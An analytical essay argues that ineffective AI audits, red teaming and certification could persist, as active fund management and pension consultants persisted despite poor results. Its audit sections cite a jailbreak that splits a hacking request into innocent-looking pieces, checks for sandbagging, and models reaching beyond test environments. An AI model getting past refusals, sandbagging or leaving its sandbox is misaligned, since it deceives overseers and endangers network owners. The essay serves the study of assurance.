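# Why Ineffective Safety Practices Might Persist in an AI Assurance Industry

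## What AI assurance providers sell and what it would mean for it to work

AI assurance is the business of checking an AI system, or the company behind it, and reporting the result to others. Private firms, non-profit research groups and government institutes provide its main services, which are audits, red teaming and certification. Until 2026, most AI companies chose whether to buy these checks. That year, the White House and several US states began to make outside checks a public commitment or a legal duty, although there is still little evidence on which checks reduce harm.

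Active fund management gives some reason to worry about doing things in that order. Fund managers pick investments to beat the market, and researchers have published evidence for decades that most fail to do so after fees, yet many clients stayed. AI auditors might also keep their clients whether or not their audits make anyone safer. This is hard to judge partly because an audit has no equivalent of a fund's published return, which anyone can compare with the market's, so even defining success takes some work.

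### The services, who pays and who relies on them

An AI audit is an outside party's examination of an AI system or developer against stated claims or criteria. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. Under this definition, the auditor verifies specific claims, such as how much computing power went into training a model, and evaluates the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks depend on deep access to information that the company does not publish, which separates an audit from the testing that any customer could do. Providers range from small research groups to established cybersecurity assessment firms.

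Red teaming is narrower. Testers try to make a system fail or cause harm, then report what they managed to do. Specialist firms offer it to developers, government institutes carry it out before some model releases, and auditors often include it in a larger job. A successful attack is solid evidence of a weakness, but failed attacks are much harder to interpret because the testers may have run out of time or ideas.

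Certification produces a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard. One recent American offering combines SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's security and related controls, with AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that involves technical testing and quarterly retests. The likely buyer is a company that wants to sell an AI agent to cautious businesses. Those customers will see the certificate but probably little of the testing behind it.

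In much of this market, the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, an arrangement known as the client-pays model. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who allow outside assessment usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a possible failure in which an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, tests only what is inside it and issues a favourable report, which customers then mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs an assessment firm that would gain from stricter rules about who may do this work, but the example is plausible regardless.

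Most of the people who rely on an assurance report don't pay for it. They include business customers, investors, insurers, regulators and members of the public who will never read it. Official testers have no client to please, but they still answer to superiors. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the US Commerce Department's AI safety centre now report informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about the centre's independence.

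### Three levels of efficacy

Efficacy is whether a practice achieves its purpose. For assurance, it is worth measuring at three levels: whether the practice finds real flaws, whether it changes what the client does, and whether it reduces harm. A practice can do well at one level and poorly at another.

Suppose a developer sells a coding model and claims that it will not help anyone break into a computer network. An auditor spends three weeks testing the model and finds that its refusals fail when a user splits the job into a dozen innocent-looking requests. Outsiders can be fairly sure the flaw is real because the auditor can show them the requests. If the auditor had found nothing, they would have had much less to go on, since a sound model and a weak audit both produce a clean report. One way to tell the two apart is a planted-flaw test, in which someone hides a known defect in a system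 and checks whether the auditor finds it.

The developer might respond by retraining the model to recognise the pattern behind the requests. It might instead block only those dozen requests and leave other variations open, dispute the finding, or ask the auditor to leave it out of the published summary. Only retraining is much of an improvement, but in every case the developer can truthfully announce that it commissioned an independent audit. To measure efficacy, someone has to test the model again later with new requests.

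Even if the developer retrains the model properly, the audit may not have prevented any harm. A criminal who would have used the model to break into a hospital's network may now fail, in which case the audit has prevented something serious. But the criminal may just as well switch to a rival model that no one has audited, or perhaps nobody would ever have found the trick. No one can tell from a single case which of these happened. Finding out whether audits prevent harm would require comparing audited and unaudited systems that are otherwise alike, with enough incidents in both groups, and for the rarest and worst harms there may never be enough.

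Assurance can also do good without finding any flaws, because a developer who expects an inspection may invest in stronger safeguards beforehand, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. When a report is unflattering, a hospital that reads it may buy from someone else. Counting the flaws in audit reports would miss these benefits, and a bad auditor could inflate the count with trivial findings.

There is some evidence for the two lower levels. Brundage and colleagues point to tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart that found safety problems before release, which developers then addressed. This doesn't show how many problems the testers missed or whether the fixes prevented any harm. The tests themselves may also be unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview of US policy ideas, calls it "notoriously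 difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

### What deeper checking involves

Two companies can both announce an independent audit even if one auditor had only an ordinary user's access to a model for two weeks and the other had broad access to the company for a year. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible. At each higher level, the auditor gets more time and access and takes fewer of the company's statements on trust.

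An AAL-1 audit of the hypothetical coding model would take a few weeks to a few months. The auditors would query several versions of the model, read its written-out reasoning and switch off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs. They would also run their own tests for dangerous abilities and do limited red teaming. They would have to rely on the company's written statements for most of what happened during training. Brundage and colleagues consider this the highest level of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI.

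An AAL-2 audit takes months at least and covers the company as well as the model. Auditors see part of the system's internals, samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. They repeat some of the developer's own evaluations to check that staff ran them as described. They look for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability in a test, and they interview people in several departments to learn how the company makes release decisions in practice. They also compare statistical signatures to confirm that the model they are testing is the one customers use. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become feasible by the middle of the year, given investment in protecting trade secrets and in standard methods. They set it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

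AAL-3 is an engagement of several years with full access to every model and the authority to examine any area of concern. AAL-4 adds continuous verification, strong enough to catch a company that is actively trying to deceive its auditors. Brundage and colleagues call this level of assurance "treaty-grade". Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible. The audits that companies can buy today, at AAL-1 and AAL-2, can pick up honest mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud.

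Brundage and colleagues argue for examining the whole company because of what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing examined but wrong about the risk. Our auditor might pass the developer's flagship product without ever testing a version with fewer filters made for one large customer. Or the developer might give the approved model a new tool a week later, so that the report describes a system no longer in use. They therefore want findings to expire automatically when their key assumptions no longer hold.

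This is a sensible account of what an auditor would need, but it covers only inputs, and a high level on the scale doesn't prove that an audit is effective. It seems very likely that an auditor with logs and staff interviews will catch things that one with only an API account will miss. Experiments are needed to find out how many more, and whether the developer then acts on them. Several of the paper's authors also come from organisations that carry out or promote assessments, so they have an interest in the field's growth. To their credit, they recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors.

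### Demand is arriving before the evidence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. A company runs controls on its models, an internal team checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process. The accord followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. It creates no regulatory requirement, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves".

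The accord's deadlines were set in December, after officials met the six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). Each agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the other deadlines and notes that there is none for the auditors to finish their work. Oddly, the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring someone to check those controls. The auditors could begin with the safety policies that the companies have already published, but each company will be writing the standards for the accord's own controls after it has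 hired its auditor. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring almost any auditor to use almost any method.

The states have gone about it in different ways.

| Measure | Who must do what | Timing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers undergo an independent audit every year | Governor signed it on 6 July 2026 |
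| California SB 813 | A state agency sets up the selection and regulation of "independent verification organizations" | Became law on 9 September 2026; the agency must act by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors join a state registry before offering or conducting an audit | Governor signed it in September 2026 |
| Virginia HB 797 | A legislative commission studies the licensing of AI auditors and recommends a law | Enacted in 2026; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |

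Only the Illinois act requires developers to have their safety practices audited. Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, reports that the bill passed with broad support, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, describes it as modelled on similar bills in California and New York. Developers must also publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which gives the auditor something definite to check against. The fullest summary of the three states' laws is *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that offered input on the Illinois wording. It lists rules on access to information, on retention and on publication of the results, but no rule requiring auditors to show that their methods can find the flaws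 they are looking for.

Audits in California remain voluntary for most firms, as CIO Dive reported when the governor signed AB 1405 and SB 813. AB 1405 sets standards of independence, transparency and integrity for the registry. These standards are worth having, but an honest, independent auditor can still use a test that does not work. SB 813 comes closer to addressing method. The official digest, which appears in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describes an independent verification organization as a body with "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of AI systems and in identifying the metrics and methodologies for doing so. Much will depend on how the agency asks applicants to demonstrate this expertise, since it could ask them to find planted flaws or only to submit CVs.

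An earlier draft of the same bill would have given developers a legal advantage if an approved body had certified their models. In a lawsuit over injury or damage, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side proved otherwise. Lawmakers dropped this provision, but it shows how a certificate can be worth buying for reasons unrelated to whether the safety practices behind it work. Brundage and colleagues list milder advantages of this kind among the benefits of audits, such as evidence for use in court, the trust of large customers and an edge in procurement. A developer can get all of these from a poor audit if judges and customers believe it is a good one.

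A later draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed in July, would have allowed but not required a new state commission to run voluntary pilot programmes to find out whether its standards were effective. This was the closest any of these measures came to checking whether the tests themselves work. The final law has no such commission, and its digest lists no pilots.

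The committee also describes a change in Anthropic's position. In 2024 the company wrote that it was "not obvious what would be appropriate or effective" in third-party testing, and that the way to learn was to build a prototype regime and "generate evidence about it". By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory testing of powerful models by a qualified third party, arguing that the risks were now "clearly here". In the passages the committee quotes, he does not base this argument on any new finding that audits work.

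That is a defensible reason to act, and it may be the only realistic one, since nobody can study the effects of audits that have not happened. But to produce the evidence, someone has to record what auditors looked for, what they missed and what developers did next, in a form that outsiders can compare. California has made a modest start by requiring each designated organisation to report every year to the agency and the legislature, beginning no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the agency uses all the time the law allows, the first reports will arrive in 2029.

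## What fund performance records show about managers' skill

A mutual fund pools many people's money for a manager to invest and publishes its returns, so investors can already look up how any fund has done, while the first official reports on California's AI auditors may be years away. Since the 1960s, economists have compared the returns of active funds with those of the market or of index funds, which track a market index at low cost instead of trying to beat it. Economists agree more about the clients' poor results than about how much skill the managers have, because a skilled manager can still earn clients no more than an index fund would.

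### Alpha and Sharpe's arithmetic

If a fund returns 12% in a year when the market returns 10%, its manager may be skilled or may just have bought riskier shares, which tend to rise more in good years and fall more in bad ones. Alpha, which is a fund's return minus that of a passive portfolio with the same exposure to risk, corrects for this. If that portfolio would have returned 13%, the fund's alpha for the year was −1 percentage point, even though the fund beat the market.

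Researchers calculate alpha before fees (gross), which better reflects what the manager achieved, and after fees (net), which is what the client got. A manager who earns a gross alpha of 0.5% and charges 1% leaves the client with a net alpha of -0.5%.

Sharpe (1991), in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*, argued from arithmetic alone that active investors as a group earn less than passive investors after costs. Suppose that passive investors own 40% of a market that returns 10%. They hold every investment in proportion to its share of the market, so they earn 10% before costs. Since the whole market also earns 10%, the active investors who own the other 60% must average 10% too. If one of them gains by buying a share just before it rises, another loses by having sold it. But active investors spend more on research and trading. If their costs are 1% and the passive investors' costs are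 0.1%, active investors earn 9% after costs and passive investors earn 9.9%.

This is nearly true by definition, but it has gaps. Pedersen (2018), in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management*, objects that passive investors have to trade too, because companies issue and buy back shares and indexes change their members. Active investors can profit from taking the other side of those trades, so as a group they may be worth some fee. (AQR, the investment firm that hosts the paper, sells active funds.) The dispute continues, and CFA Institute's *From Sharpe to Pedersen* (2025) sides with Pedersen.

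The other gap matters more here. Berk and van Binsbergen point out in *Measuring Managerial Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2012) that Sharpe's active group contains everyone who doesn't hold the market, including amateurs trading from home. Professional managers could therefore beat the market year after year at the amateurs' expense without contradicting Sharpe's arithmetic. Finding out whether they do requires checking their performance records.

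### Jensen's 115 funds

Jensen (1968), in *The Performance of Mutual Funds in the Period 1945-1964*, did this for 115 American funds, each with between 10 and 20 years of data. For each fund he estimated the equation

fund return − safe return = α + β × (market return − safe return) + error

The safe return is the return on a one-year government bond. β measures how strongly the fund moved with the market, and α is the average yearly return left after accounting for that risk. The average β was 0.84, which means the funds took less risk than the market, so the adjustment, if anything, made the managers look better than a raw comparison of returns would have.

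The average alpha was −1.1% a year after expenses, with 76 funds below zero and 39 above. When Jensen added management expenses back, the average rose to −0.4%. He couldn't add back brokerage commissions because he lacked full data on them. For 1955 to 1964, where his expense data were best, the average with management expenses added back was −0.1%. After a small allowance for the cash that funds must keep on hand, he found it hard to say that this differed from zero.

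Only three of the 115 funds had a net alpha significantly above zero at the 5% level. Luck alone should produce five or six such funds in a group of that size, so these three were not evidence of skill. Jensen warned against relying too heavily on these significance tests, since returns may not follow the bell curve that the tests assume. He also left open whether the funds were worth having for other reasons, and noted that they did an excellent job of spreading their clients' risk.

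### Fama and French's simulated managers

An average alpha near zero could mean that all managers are mediocre, or that good and bad ones cancel out. Jensen's sample was too small to settle this. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, had 3,156 active funds that invested mainly in US shares, with monthly returns from January 1984 to September 2006. Their fullest regression extends Jensen's:

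R<sub>it</sub> − R<sub>ft</sub> = a<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub>(R<sub>Mt</sub> − R<sub>ft</sub>) + s<sub>i</sub>SMB<sub>t</sub> + h<sub>i</sub>HML<sub>t</sub> + m<sub>i</sub>MOM<sub>t</sub> + e<sub>it</sub>

The left side is fund i's return in month t above the safe rate, and the first bracket is the market's return above the safe rate. SMB is the return of small companies minus that of big ones. HML is the return of shares that are cheap relative to the company's book value minus that of expensive ones, and MOM is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Including these terms avoids crediting a manager for simply buying small companies during a decade when they did well. The remaining return, a<sub>i</sub>, is the estimate of alpha. Fama and French also ran the regression without MOM (the three-factor version) and with the market term alone.

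They first treated all the funds as one big portfolio, weighted by size. Its gross alpha was between −0.18% and 0.13% a year, and they could not distinguish it from zero in any version. Its net alpha was between −0.81% and −1.13%. Together, the managers had in effect held the market portfolio and charged investors fees for doing so. Index funds over the same period had a net alpha close to zero.

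To look for good managers hidden in this total, Fama and French needed to know how far apart the funds' records would be through luck alone. They worked it out by simulation:

1. They subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its monthly returns. The fund kept its ups and downs, but its true alpha was now zero.
2. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the period, allowing repeats, and used the same months for every fund, so that funds which rose and fell together in reality also did so in the simulation.
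3. They estimated each fund's alpha again from these months and divided it by its standard error. The result, a t-statistic, allows a fair comparison between short or erratic records and long or steady ones.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times and compared the simulated spread of t-statistics with the real one.

In the tests on net returns, a manager with a true alpha of zero is just good enough to earn back all the costs. The real funds did worse than simulated funds with such managers at almost every rank. In the three-factor version, the middle fund had a t-statistic of −0.62, compared with roughly zero in the simulations. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3% a year for as long as they were in the sample, which would impress most clients. But in about 90% of the simulated histories, the fund at that rank had a higher t-statistic than the real one,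 so most of these funds were probably lucky. Only the top 3% or so looked like they had managers who could cover their costs, and even they fell slightly short once the regression included momentum.

Returns before fees show more evidence of skill. The real t-statistics were more spread out at both ends than luck could easily explain, so some managers were truly good and some truly bad. Fama and French then added skill to the simulations by drawing each fund's true gross alpha from a bell curve centred on zero. A standard deviation of 1.25% a year fitted best, with a plausible range of 0.75% to 1.75%. On that estimate, about one manager in six has a true gross alpha above 1.25%, and about one in forty has more than 2.5%. The average fund in the sample charged roughly 1.3% a year, judging by the gap between gross and net alpha, so perhaps one manager in six was good enough to cover a typical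 fee. Managers with high true alpha were even rarer among funds with more than $250 million.

*Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Harvey and Liu, 2022) criticizes Fama and French's simulations, in which a fund that existed for only part of the period can end up with fewer months of returns than it really had. The paper shows that this undersampling can make the test miss skill even when some funds earn large risk-adjusted returns, so Fama and French may have undercounted the best managers. It also shows that a rival method, which had produced much more optimistic results, finds skill where there is none. The undersampling doesn't affect Fama and French's result for the funds as a whole, which needs no simulation.

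### The scorecards in 2026

Fama and French's data stop in 2006, but two firms still publish regular counts of how many active funds succeed. One of them, S&P Dow Jones Indices, sells the indexes that many index funds track, so it gains when investors move from active managers to index funds. Its *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) found that 67% of active funds that invest in large US companies trailed the S&P 500 in the first half of 2026, compared with 79% in 2025 as a whole.

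Results over such short periods vary a lot. According to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *SPIVA U.S. Mid-Year 2025* (2025), only 54% of large-cap funds trailed in the first half of 2025, and the industry seemed on course for its best year since 2022. Over longer periods the results are worse and steadier. Ganti, Di Gioia and Flaherty, in *SPIVA Institutional Scorecard*, report that 90% of US domestic equity funds trailed over the ten years to the end of 2025. Swedroe, in *Active Management's Persistent Failure*, gives a figure of 95% over twenty years. S&P includes funds that closed along the way because leaving them out would remove many of the failures from the record.

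Morningstar, a fund research firm, sets a slightly more realistic test. An index has no costs and nobody can buy one directly, so Morningstar compares active funds with actual index funds after fees. An active fund succeeds if it survives the period and beats their average. These are the success rates to June 2026 in Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026):

| Type of fund | One year | Ten years |
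| --- | --- | --- |
| All active funds in the study | 40% | 25% |
| US large companies | 27% | 13% |
| US mid-sized companies | 47% | 25% |
| US small companies | 49% | 29% |
| Foreign and global shares | about 44% | 27% |
| Real estate | 61% | 43% |
| Bonds | 52% | 45% |

*Active funds gained ground in 2026, but 75% still trail passive* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that funds that buy fast-growing large companies were the worst category, with only 5% succeeding over ten years. At the other end, 70% of diversified emerging-market funds beat their passive rivals in the latest year. S&P's figures also show a good period for managers investing abroad, with only 38% of emerging-market funds and 35% of international small-company funds trailing in the first half of 2026. Over ten years, 33% of the cheapest fifth of funds succeeded, compared with 20% of the most expensive fifth.

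Neither firm's count measures alpha, though. Morningstar points out that active bond funds tend to lend to riskier borrowers than index funds do, which has earned them higher returns recently. Part of their success may be a reward for risk that a passive investor could also have taken. Similarly, a large-cap manager could have beaten the S&P 500 in early 2026 just by holding some smaller companies, since S&P's small-company index rose 24% while the S&P 500 rose 10%. The counts also leave out the size of wins and losses. About a quarter of large-cap value funds, which buy cheap-looking large companies, succeeded over ten years, but the average dollar in active funds of this type earned 11.7% a year, the same as in passive ones.

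The effect of fees is clearest in bonds. Ganti and colleagues found that over the ten years to the end of 2025, 38% of bond mutual funds trailed their benchmarks before fees and 73% trailed after fees. Most of these managers beat the benchmark, but not by enough to cover their fees. Fees explain less of the underperformance of equity funds, 71% of which trailed before fees and 87% after.

### The case that skill exists

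Berk and van Binsbergen (2013), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, a later version of their 2012 paper, argue that neither net nor gross alpha is the right measure of skill. Investors who notice a good manager send more money, and a bigger fund is harder to run well. The money may keep coming until clients earn no more than they would in an index fund. In that case, a net alpha of zero shows that investors compete for good managers but doesn't measure how good those managers are.

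Gross alpha has a different problem, which is that it ignores size. A manager who earns 10% above the benchmark on a $1 million fund has made $100,000. One who earns 1% above it on $10 billion has made $100 million. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore multiply the two:

value added = size of fund × (gross return − benchmark return)

This is the money the manager extracts from financial markets. It equals the fund's fees plus its clients' gains against the benchmark, or minus their losses.

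A good example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, Lynch had a gross alpha of 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, it was 0.2% a month on a fund that grew past $10 billion. The dollar value he added rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, though anyone looking at alpha alone might think that his early luck had run out.

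By this measure, the average fund added about $2 million a year, or $3.2 million in the published version, *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015). Differences between managers lasted for up to ten years, which is hard to explain by luck. Investors also seemed to recognize skilled managers. A manager's current pay, which depends mostly on how much clients have invested in the fund, predicted future value added better than the manager's past value added did.

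This is strong evidence, and the poor persistence of fund returns does not refute it. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2024* found that top-half US equity funds stayed in the top half for five years less often than chance would predict, which S&P takes as a sign of luck. But S&P ranks funds by their returns, and on Berk and van Binsbergen's account, a successful fund's returns should fade as it grows. Fama and French also distrust such rankings, because short-term returns are mostly noise.

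Berk and van Binsbergen also use a different benchmark. They compare each fund with the Vanguard index funds that investors could buy at the time, whereas Fama and French use theoretical portfolios that have no trading costs. Against Vanguard's funds, average net alpha was so close to zero that the shortfall found in earlier research disappeared. However, about half of the value added came from diversification, which index funds also provide, and only the other half from picking shares and timing the market. And in the 2012 version, when Berk and van Binsbergen weighted the results by all the money invested in each period, the average investor trailed the benchmark by 0.7 percentage points a year, which is not far from Fama and French's figure.

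If they are right about skill, it is false that managers as a group have none, and a client's poor return does not show that the manager is incompetent. Most managers might still lack skill. The 2012 version reports that the average manager added about $2 million a year and the top tenth about $24 million each. At those averages, ten managers would add $20 million between them and the best of them would add $24 million, so the other nine would have a combined loss of about $4 million. This calculation is rough, since the two averages may use different weights and some of the top tenth were surely lucky, but it suggests that the average can be positive even if most managers add nothing. The practical lesson for clients hardly changes, because even on the most favourable of these estimates the average client does about as well as in an index fund.

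### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Even if some managers are skilled, a client will have difficulty finding one because returns vary a great deal from year to year. The economist Cochrane explains in his teaching notes on Fama and French that the part of an average return that could be luck shrinks only with the square root of time.

Say that a fund's tracking error is 5%, meaning that the gap between its yearly return and its benchmark's has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After T years, the standard error of the average gap is 5% ÷ √T. The t-statistic is alpha divided by this standard error, and researchers usually want it to be at least about 2. Solving for T gives

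years needed = (t × tracking error ÷ alpha)²

On Fama and French's estimate, a manager with a true alpha of 1.25% is better than about five-sixths of managers. A client would need (2 × 5 ÷ 1.25)² = 8² = 64 years of returns to expect a t-statistic of 2 for this manager. A manager with twice the alpha would need 16 years, still a large part of a career. Even after that long, each manager would have about an even chance of falling short, because 2 is only the average result. A client who searches through thousands of funds will also find many false positives. If none of the managers had any skill, more than 70 of Fama and French's 3,156 funds would still reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck.

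Clients may also use other evidence, such as how a manager works, which could explain why their choices of where to invest predicted future value added so well in Berk and van Binsbergen's data. But the return record alone will seldom identify a good manager in time to be useful, even though it is public, precise and updated every month.

AI auditors have no performance record like fund managers', but testing them on systems with deliberately planted flaws could produce one much faster. A fund manager goes through each market period only once, while an auditor could examine fifty such systems in a few months. After about thirty tests, it would be easy to distinguish an auditor who finds 80% of the flaws from one who finds 40%.

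## Why clients kept hiring managers who did not beat the market

Studies of pension funds and their advisers find little sign that expertise led the funds to better managers. Pension funds pay professionals to check a manager's record, which ordinary savers might never do, and they place billions of dollars at a time, often with expert advice. They should therefore be the clients least likely to stay with a manager who gets poor results. They are also a closer comparison for AI assurance than households are, since many of its buyers will be companies with expert staff.

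### Hiring and firing by pension funds

A plan sponsor is an organisation that runs a pension plan, endowment or similar fund and hires outside firms to invest the money. *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors* (Goyal and Wahal, 2008) covers the decisions of 3,400 sponsors between 1994 and 2003. Sponsors tended to hire managers who had recently done much better than their benchmarks, but the managers stopped doing so once hired. LeCompte cites a 2006 draft in which new managers of US shares had excess returns of 12.0% before hiring and 0.7% afterwards.

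Sponsors fired managers for various reasons, including poor returns. The fired managers then mostly earned about the same as their benchmarks, and sometimes more. Goyal and Wahal also found that sponsors who replaced one manager with another would have done just as well by keeping the first. Moving money between managers has costs, so the average switch probably left the sponsor slightly worse off.

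Luck would produce this pattern, since there is no reason to expect a manager hired after a lucky run to repeat it. The pattern would also appear if, as Berk and van Binsbergen argue, new money erodes a good manager's advantage. Either way, the sponsors were paying for a search that did not raise their returns.

A follow-up study, *Choosing Investment Managers* (Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz, 2020), examined how sponsors placed $1.6 trillion between 2002 and 2017. Past returns again influenced hiring, but so did personal connections between people at the investment firm and people at the plan or its consultant. The published version estimates that connections influenced hiring about as much as past performance did. A connection could help a sponsor if it provided information about a manager that was missing from the return record. But connected firms did no better than others after hiring, and in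 the 2020 version the chosen firms as a group earned significantly less than the ones that sponsors had passed over.

### What consultants recommended

Many sponsors rely on investment consultants, who rate fund managers and usually draw up the shortlist that trustees choose from. In 2011, consultants advised on almost $25 trillion worldwide. Because consultants disclose little about their past recommendations, few researchers had studied them before *Picking winners?* (Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez, 2013) used survey data from Greenwich Associates, a research firm.

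Each year from 1999 to 2011, Greenwich asked an average of 29 consultants which funds they recommended and how they rated the firms that ran them. By 2011 the consultants in the survey had 90% of the world consulting market. Jenkinson and colleagues matched the answers to the returns of funds that invested in US shares, about 1,900 in an average year. They could see how many consultants had recommended a fund but not which ones, so their results apply to the profession as a whole and not to any one consulting firm.

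Past performance had little influence on consultants' recommendations. A fund at the top of the performance rankings could expect only half a recommendation more than one at the bottom. "Soft" factors, such as whether the consultants thought the manager capable and the investment philosophy consistent, mattered far more. A fund rated at the top on these could expect about six more recommendations than one at the bottom. Some of this may be circular, because a consultant who already likes a fund will probably also call its manager capable. But using soft factors is reasonable in principle, because it can take decades of returns to tell skill from luck.

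Consultants' recommendations moved a lot of money. When a third of consultants added a fund to their lists, the fund grew by about 10%, or $0.8 billion, within a year, beyond what its returns would explain. Yet when Jenkinson and colleagues counted every recommendation equally, the recommended funds returned 7.13% a year before fees, one percentage point less than the funds no consultant recommended. When they weighted funds by size, they found no significant difference.

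Fund size explains most of this. The average recommended fund held $4 billion and the average unrecommended one $0.8 billion, and larger funds tended to do worse. Consultants may have had little choice but to recommend large funds, since a small fund can't easily absorb a large pension plan's money. They could also argue, following Berk and van Binsbergen, that they had found real skill but that their clients' money then diluted its effect on returns. If so, recommended funds should have shown an advantage once the researchers adjusted for size. The adjusted advantage was at most 0.32 percentage points a year, too small to distinguish from zero. Funds that were gaining recommendations also did no better over the next one or two years than funds that were losing them, so the problem wasn't just that consultants kept funds on their lists for too long.

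The study covers only US shares, where picking winners may be especially difficult. Consultants also help sponsors set goals and divide money between shares, bonds and other assets, and that advice may well be worth its price.

### How consultants measured their own success

Trustees who asked a consultant for evidence would have seen much more impressive claims. *Virtual Reality?* (Cookson, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the claims of three leading consultants, which together had about 60% of the UK market, with their actual recommendations from 2006 to 2015. The UK's financial regulator had obtained both, along with the calculations behind the claims, during an inquiry into the industry.

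On average, the consultants claimed that their recommended funds had beaten the benchmark by 1.73% a year. Cookson and colleagues compared each recommended fund with all available funds in the same narrow category, such as large US companies whose shares look cheap. The recommended funds earned 0.20% a year less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Cookson and colleagues traced much of the gap to four practices, and estimated how much each would add to the reported excess return if a consultant used it alone:

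| Practice | Why it flatters the consultant | Added return per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing recommended funds with an index instead of similar funds | The average institutional fund beat its index before fees | 0.65 points |
| Including simulated and "backfilled" returns | Funds that join a database late are more likely to supply their earlier returns if these were good | 0.34 points |
| Counting only funds that kept a top rating for a set period | Funds that disappoint and lose the rating drop out | 0.48 points |
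| Leaving out some funds and categories | Closed funds were more likely to be missing | Not statistically significant |

The choice of comparison made the largest difference to how good the consultants' recommendations looked. Before fees, recommended funds outperformed their managers' chosen benchmarks by an average of 0.45% a year. But all available funds outperformed theirs by 0.37%, and funds that the consultants had told clients to avoid did so by 0.50%, so a trustee who picked funds at random would have had similar results.

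One consultant usually counted only funds that had held its top rating for at least five years. If it downgraded a disappointing fund after four years and nine months, the fund was left out of the five-year figures. Two of the consultants included 81% of the recommended funds that were still open to investors in their calculations, but only 51% of those that had closed, merged or stopped reporting.

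None of this required false data. The four practices explained between 54% and 71% of each firm's gap, and some of the remainder came from more innocent differences in data and weighting. The consultants may have believed their figures. But each firm used a different method and kept most of the details private, so trustees could not correct the claims. They also could not use the claims to rank the firms, because firms that claimed better results did not reliably achieve them.

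An AI auditor could build a similar record without lying. It could report how rarely its clients have serious incidents without giving the rate for similar unaudited companies, or it could leave out clients that went out of business.

### Whether trustees wanted protection from blame

Perhaps trustees were paying consultants for protection from blame rather than for better returns. Trustees are responsible for other people's pensions, and many are not investment specialists. If they choose a manager themselves and the manager does badly, members will ask why. If they followed a leading consultant's advice, they have a respectable answer, although the members have lost just as much. Trustees would then have a reason to hire consultants even if the consultants' picks were no better than chance. Cookson and colleagues trace this argument to Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny in 1992.

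Some evidence supports this. According to Jenkinson and colleagues, Goyal and Wahal found that the sponsors most sensitive to bad headlines were also the most likely to use consultants. Goyal and Wahal estimated that 82% of public sponsors in the US used one, compared with 50% of corporate sponsors. Jones and Martinez found that sponsors followed consultants' recommendations even when these went against their own expectations of how a manager would perform.

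The recommended funds were also fairly safe choices for someone worried about criticism. Cookson and colleagues found that they strayed a little less from their benchmarks than similar funds did (a tracking error of 3.29% compared with 3.54%) and were less likely to finish among either the worst or the best funds in their category.

All of these findings have other explanations. Public sponsors may use consultants more because they have less expertise. Jenkinson and colleagues note that larger sponsors use them less, presumably because they can hire good staff. A trustee who sincerely trusts an expert will also follow advice they disagree with. Funds that stay close to their benchmarks are easier to monitor. And UK law requires pension trustees to take qualified advice before investing, so their hiring a consultant reveals little about their motives.

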